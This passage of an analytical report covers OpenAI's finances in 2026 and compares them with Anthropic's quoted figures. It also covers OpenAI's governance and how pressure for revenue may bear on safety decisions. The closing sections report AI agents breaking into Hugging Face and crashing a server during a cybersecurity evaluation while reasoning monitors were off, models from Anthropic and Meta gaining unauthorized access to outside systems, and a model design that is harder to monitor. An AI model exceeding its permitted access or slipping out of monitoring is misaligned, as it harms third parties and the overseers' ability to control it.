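In June 2026 Rolfes calculated that OpenAI would need free cash flow of $95 billion to $105 billion in 2030 to justify its $852 billion valuation. He assumed that investors wanted a return of 10% a year and that free cash flow would grow by 3% a year after 2030.

A simplified version of the calculation gives nearly the same answer. At 10% a year, $852 billion has to grow to about $1,372 billion in five years. A business whose cash flow grows by 3% a year forever is worth its yearly cash flow divided by the difference between the two rates, which is 7%. The required cash flow is therefore:

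852 × 1.10⁵ × (10% − 3%) ≈ $96 billion

That is about two and a half times the $39 billion surplus in the early-2026 forecast. The cap on payments to Microsoft might raise the surplus to as much as $94 billion, which would close most of the gap. Rolfes also assumes OpenAI keeps 15% to 25% of its revenue as free cash flow. At those margins, the $350 billion of revenue in the July forecast would yield $53 billion to $88 billion, which is still too little.

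The result depends heavily on the two rates. Rolfes used a required return of 12% for Anthropic, although he rates it as the better business. Using 12% for OpenAI would raise its required cash flow to about $135 billion. However, 3% is a growth rate for a mature business, so if OpenAI were still growing quickly in 2030, a lower cash flow that year could justify the price.

Rolfes contrasts the required cash flow with a negative cash flow of $10 billion to $30 billion in 2030, which he derives from first-quarter results. Morningstar's *OpenAI is going public as the worst value among its peers* repeats the comparison. Rolfes assumes revenue of only $90 billion to $120 billion in 2030, but OpenAI now expects $105 billion in 2027. Rolfes's claim that OpenAI is "3x–7x below" the required cash flow also can't be right, because a multiple like that can't describe the gap between a negative number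 and a positive one. The range roughly fits the gap in revenue, since he calculates that OpenAI would need revenue of $380 billion to $700 billion.

At the $1.25 trillion valuation in OpenAI's latest funding round, the simplified calculation gives yearly cash flow of about $141 billion after five years, in 2031.

### Anthropic's forecast and results

Anthropic is the closest available comparison because it also develops leading models and pays for research computing. In summer 2025, it expected to break even in 2028. It planned to burn about a third of its revenue in 2026 and 9% in 2027, according to Smith, compared with OpenAI's 57% in both years. OpenAI's 2026 burn will actually be about 130% of revenue.

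Anthropic made an operating profit well before 2028. The updated prospectus it filed on 2 November 2026, before its stock market listing, shows a profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The second quarter was its only profitable one in the past seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Anthropic came close to breaking even over the first nine months of the year, with an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion.

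The table compares its third quarter with OpenAI's.

| July–September 2026, $ billion | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.0 | 17.0 |
| Operating costs | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Operating result | −13.5 | −0.6 |
| Adjusted operating result | −10.9 | about +2.5 |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | +15% |

OpenAI's operating result was $12.9 billion worse. Lower revenue accounts for about $7 billion of that difference and higher costs for about $6 billion. Landymore, citing the Financial Times, reports that the loss in this one quarter was larger than Anthropic's total operating losses since its founding.

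Anthropic gives two main causes for its third-quarter loss. It bought $5 billion of computing under short-term agreements, which cost much more than its long-term contracts. It also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches its employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, even after counting employees' share-based pay.

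A temporary discount on computing also helped Anthropic's second-quarter profit. According to Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, the company rents computing from SpaceX and paid a reduced price until the full rate of $1.25 billion a month began in July. He proposed the third quarter as a test of whether the improvement would last. Most of the improvement did last, since Nolan gives an adjusted margin of 19% for the second quarter and 15% for the third.

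#### Customers

Businesses provide about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, compared with about half of OpenAI's. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the token, so heavier use raises revenue as well as costs. In ChatGPT, heavier use by subscribers and free users mostly adds cost.

Anthropic is also vulnerable, because customers who pay by use can quickly spend less or demand lower prices. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Rolfes estimated in June that more than 1,000 customers were each paying it over $1 million a year, so losing a few hundred of them would reduce revenue far more than losing a few hundred ChatGPT subscribers would.

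#### Research and computing

Anthropic spends much less on computing per dollar of revenue than OpenAI does. Rolfes puts Anthropic's cost at 71 cents in the first quarter of 2026 and a projected 56 cents in the second. OpenAI's computing budget of about $50 billion for the year works out to roughly $1.43 per dollar of revenue.

Rolfes treats the share of revenue that Anthropic didn't spend on computing, 44 cents per dollar in the second quarter, as its gross margin. This probably understates the margin, because the other 56 cents seems to include computing for research. MarketWatch reports that computing and infrastructure made up more than half of Anthropic's $34.5 billion in expenses over nine months, which works out to at least 52 cents per dollar of revenue for all purposes.

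Anthropic also plans to spend only about a quarter as much as OpenAI on research in 2028. It has avoided image and video generation, which takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI moved in the same direction in 2026 when it cut back its video product, Sora, according to Rolfes.

#### Accounting

The two companies count partner sales differently, but this changes revenue and costs by the same amount, so it can't explain the difference in their operating results.

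Both companies' net losses are poor guides to how their businesses are doing. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts Anthropic's net loss at $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, of which $94 billion came from an accounting charge on its financing agreements. The charge reflects a rise in Anthropic's valuation, as a similar charge did at OpenAI. The adjusted figures are easier to compare because both exclude stock-based pay, but Anthropic's also exclude the donation charges.

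The evidence also differs in quality because Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, published its results in a filing with the securities regulator and is legally responsible for their accuracy.

#### Whether Anthropic's lead is secure

Anthropic's results show that a leading AI developer can come close to paying for its research out of revenue, but not that OpenAI can do the same by 2030. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times what it was a year earlier, while its spending on computing and infrastructure was less than five times as high. OpenAI's revenue roughly tripled over the same period, and the two companies compete for many of the same business customers.

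Anthropic is also taking on larger obligations. It has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $447.5 billion by the end of 2030 and $69.8 billion by September 2027. The last amount is slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue, so if its sales stopped growing, those payments alone would use up all its revenue.

But it is better prepared than OpenAI for a bad year. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and it raised another $81 billion when it listed in November. It warns in its prospectus that it does not expect revenue to keep growing at similar rates.

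### Amazon and Uber

Defenders of loss-making technology companies often point to Amazon and Uber, which lost money for years before they became profitable. EMARKETER gives estimates of how much they and the carmaker Tesla lost in their unprofitable years.

| Company | Time | Approximate loss, $ billion | Time for OpenAI to burn as much in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | almost 5 years | 1 | 8 days |
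| Tesla | 9 years | 9 | 10 weeks |
| Uber | 6 years | 18 | less than 5 months |

The last column uses OpenAI's expected cash burn of $45 billion for the year. EMARKETER mixes cash flow and profit and doesn't appear to adjust for inflation, but neither could explain differences this large. Deutsche Bank's analysts wrote that no startup in history had operated with losses anywhere near this large.

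Investors can accept a larger loss from a larger business, and OpenAI's revenue of about $35 billion a year is far more than Amazon had when it was losing money. But OpenAI is burning more than its entire revenue in 2026, so its losses are large even in proportion to its sales.

The companies also lost money on different things. Amazon built warehouses and delivery systems that it could use for many years. Uber spent heavily on discounts for passengers and bonuses for drivers, which it could reduce once it was established in a city. OpenAI could similarly limit the free version of ChatGPT.

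However, most of OpenAI's loss comes from research, and its models lose much of their commercial value within a year. Uber, by contrast, did not have to rebuild its driver network every few months to keep its passengers. To become profitable as Uber did, OpenAI needs its revenue to outgrow its research spending, which it plans to keep increasing until 2029.

Amazon and Uber are also examples people remember because they succeeded. Many other companies lost money for years and then failed, so the two cases show that large early losses can end in profit, but not how often they do.

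## How the finances bear on safety decisions

OpenAI needs fast revenue growth to meet its forecast, which gives it a financial reason to release models quickly, even when a safety problem is a reason to wait. In September 2026, its chief executive said publicly that safety came before a stock market listing.

### The safety reason for delaying the listing

On 11 September 2026, Sam Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not list its shares that year. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public" because of what was happening with AI safety. OpenAI still had to work out what safety would require and how companies and governments could cooperate. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reports that he was happy "to be able to do that as a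 private company".

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the week of the interview, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Altman also told his staff that OpenAI was considering slowing its most advanced work.

But 2027 was already the likely date for the listing, and earlier reports had given other reasons for the delay. In June, The New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning toward a delay, partly because SpaceX's shares had jumped and then tumbled after its listing. Altman was also holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion, according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026). In August, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will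 go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Stan (2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*) counts valuation, readiness and safety as three successive explanations, but adds that the first two don't make the safety explanation untrue.

Altman's statement therefore ruled out only the last few months of 2026, which Friar had left open. OpenAI also had an unstated financial reason to wait. A prospectus that autumn would have shown investors that the company lost about $1.50 for each dollar of sales in the second quarter.

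OpenAI's later statements about 2027 put more weight on business. Its president, Greg Brockman, said on 4 November that the company expected to be ready to go public in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). On 3 December he told staff in a memo that "time-discounted revenue" was now the company's most important measure, ahead of weekly users (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*). This measure counts a dollar of sales expected next year as less than a dollar of sales today. He also wrote that most projects should aim for results in about six months.

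Brockman also told staff to resist any pressure that would get in the way of OpenAI's mission, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026). Neither account of the memo mentions a safety condition for the listing.

### Who can decide to slow down

Since October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled the public benefit corporation that runs the business. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out most of the Foundation's known powers. OpenAI accepted them in return for the state not objecting to the restructuring.

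| Who | Documented powers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them; must approve a sale of the company or a change to its mission |
| The foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Can require safety measures and halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it |
| The corporation's board | Oversees the business; may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, in safety and security matters |
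| Microsoft and other investors | No part in appointing directors |

The foundation's approval rights don't cover budgets or computing contracts, so the corporation's board and managers decide whether to make cuts to save money. If the foundation's directors thought OpenAI was spending too much on research, they could replace that board.

The committee's power to slow research for safety reasons is less clear. It has an effective right to approve actions "relating to safety and security", but OpenAI hasn't published its definition of those words, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of the restructuring. A very large training run could count as a safety matter, an ordinary business decision or both.

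The committee has used its power over releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had "formally requested a delay of models" twice and met no pushback. He said its requests for more information had delayed models many other times. The public doesn't know which models these were or how long the delays lasted.

Briefly delaying a model release need not cost OpenAI much. Its annualized revenue rose by about 20% in July 2026 after it released new models. Sales had averaged about $2.2 billion a month in the second quarter, so holding those models back would have cost roughly $450 million in sales per month. OpenAI expects to burn, on average, more than eight times that much cash each month in 2026. A delay would cost more if customers switched to a rival in the meantime.

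Critics doubt that the foundation is independent enough to use its powers when the stakes are high. In October 2025 Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's later testimony is some evidence that it has. Hedley, a former employee quoted in *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, objects that the power to dismiss directors means little when nearly the same people sit on both boards. Todor Markov, another former employee, is more hopeful because state attorneys general can enforce the foundation directors' legal duty to the mission.

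OpenAI agreed to reduce the overlap between the foundation's and the corporation's boards. Within a year of the restructuring, at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, were to be off the corporation's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, Not For Private Gain reported that Kolter was still the only foundation director not on the corporation's board. OpenAI had added two directors to both boards, and each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer. The group also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has its own staff for overseeing the business.

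Investors influence OpenAI mainly through their ability to refuse it the money it needs. Microsoft may also have rights under its contracts with OpenAI that the memorandum doesn't cover.

A stock market listing would not in itself end the foundation's control, which lasts as long as the foundation holds a special class of shares. The foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its sole right to appoint directors. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that these rights, and the committee's contract with the corporation, would survive a listing.

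The financial pressure would probably increase even if the legal powers stayed the same. OpenAI would have to publish its results every quarter, and a safety delay that hurt sales could lower its share price. That would reduce the value of employees' shares and the amount OpenAI could raise by selling more shares. When Altman defended the company's complicated structure in September, he said, according to Ma, that OpenAI needed the freedom to put its mission ahead of what looks best for the company and its shareholders.

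### What an agreed slowdown would do to the forecast

If OpenAI cut its research alone, it would risk losing customers to rivals that kept improving their models. An agreement among the leading companies would reduce that risk. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Altman suggested that a pact might be close. He said OpenAI had discussed pausing at new levels of capability to give safety work time to advance, and that foreign governments should ideally take part. Korbak, Wang and Balesni report in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier.

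The effect on OpenAI's finances depends on what companies agree to limit. Suppose they froze research computing at its 2027 level, which for OpenAI is about $65 billion a year in the early-2026 forecast. If everything else went as planned, its cash flow would change as follows.

| $ billion | Forecast cash flow | Cash flow with research compute frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | −57 | −57 |
| 2028 | −85 | −29 |
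| 2029 | −51 | about +5 |
| 2030 | +39 | about +74 |

OpenAI would have its first cash surplus in 2029, a year earlier than planned. It would burn a total of about $32 billion from 2026 to 2030 instead of $179 billion, and could cover that with money it has already raised.

Slower sales growth would reduce this benefit. The freeze would save about $35 billion in 2030. At OpenAI's forecast gross margins of 52% to 67%, a revenue shortfall of 19% to 24% that year would cancel the saving. If OpenAI had to pay for its computing whether or not customers used it, a 13% shortfall would cancel it. Revenue would fall 13% to 24% short if it grew by 50% to 57% a year after 2027, instead of the planned 64%. Even then, OpenAI would have a $39 billion surplus in 2030 and would have burned less cash before that.

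Existing computing contracts would probably prevent only a small part of the saving in 2028. At the forecast margins, OpenAI would need $41 billion to $60 billion of computing that year to serve users. Adding $65 billion for research brings the total to between $106 billion and $125 billion. The two available estimates of its commitments for 2028 are $80 billion and $112 billion, so it would pay for at most $6 billion of capacity it didn't need. Both estimates predate its July 2026 spending plans, and any contracts it has signed since would raise that figure. Spare capacity would be hard to rent out, because other AI companies would be cutting their research at the same time.

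A pause that delayed releases without limiting research spending would make the forecast worse. OpenAI expected revenue to rise by about $62 billion between 2027 and 2028. If a pause pushed all its sales back by three months, OpenAI would lose about a quarter of that increase, or $15 billion, in 2028. Its cash burn that year would rise from $85 billion to between $93 billion and $100 billion, depending on how much its computing costs fell with sales.

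Either kind of slowdown could help models earn back their development costs by keeping them in service longer. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would have needed ten months of gross profit to cover its development costs, but OpenAI replaced it after four months. The benefit would shrink if some developers stayed outside the agreement, because the makers of freely downloadable models were only about four months behind in early 2026 and could catch up during a longer pause.

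A spending limit would therefore give OpenAI a financial motive to support a slowdown, whereas a simple delay would not. This motive doesn't establish why Altman supports a slowdown, since concern about safety would lead him to the same position.

### Whether the need for revenue has weakened safety work

There is stronger evidence of failures in OpenAI's safety work than there is that the need for revenue caused them.

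The most direct accusation comes from Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. When he left for Anthropic in 2024, he accused OpenAI of letting safety "take a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025). He had seen the company from the inside, but his statement is general and predates most of the spending in the current forecast.

The Hugging Face break-in is better documented. According to Not For Private Gain, which cites OpenAI's disclosures, OpenAI staff on 27 June linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that nobody needed to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later. Its software for monitoring the models' written reasoning did not run on the evaluations involved. The group argues that the hack was foreseeable and asks whether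 OpenAI considered only its mission, as it had promised. Resuming the tests so soon is consistent with haste, but none of these details shows that anyone was thinking about revenue.

Not For Private Gain also argues that OpenAI has weakened its written commitments. Its older safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires it to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability in certain fields. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework without that requirement. Commercial pressure could explain the omission, but so could legal caution, because California can penalize OpenAI for violating the second framework. The Preparedness Framework remains in force, although OpenAI had gone 17 months without updating it.

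Astra, a model that OpenAI was preparing to release in September, may have involved a direct trade-off between cost and safety. Not For Private Gain reports a rumor that Astra used a technique that made it smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in the autumn, says he had worked on finding out why models of this class had become harder to monitor. His account supports the claim that monitoring became harder, but not the claim that OpenAI accepted this to save money.

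Korbak and his two colleagues wrote to OpenAI's safety bodies in October that their dismissals had left other employees afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They denied leaking information about the new architectures and said they had acted within the company's norms. They didn't blame commercial pressure, and the letter gives only their side of the dispute.

There is also evidence that OpenAI has put safety ahead of speed. Kolter testified under oath about the delayed releases. OpenAI paused some training and evaluation of Astra as the model approached a critical level of hacking ability. In August it promised new safeguards and slower training while it updated its framework, and it restarted its largest training run ten days later, on 28 August.

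Brockman's December memo is too recent to have had a visible effect. Safety research that brings in no sales within six months could get less support under the new priorities, although Brockman also promised to keep making some long-term investments.

Large losses do not seem necessary for failures of this kind. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, even though Anthropic was close to breaking even in 2026 and Meta makes a large profit. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious. Commercial pressure could still have contributed, since all three companies compete to release better models.
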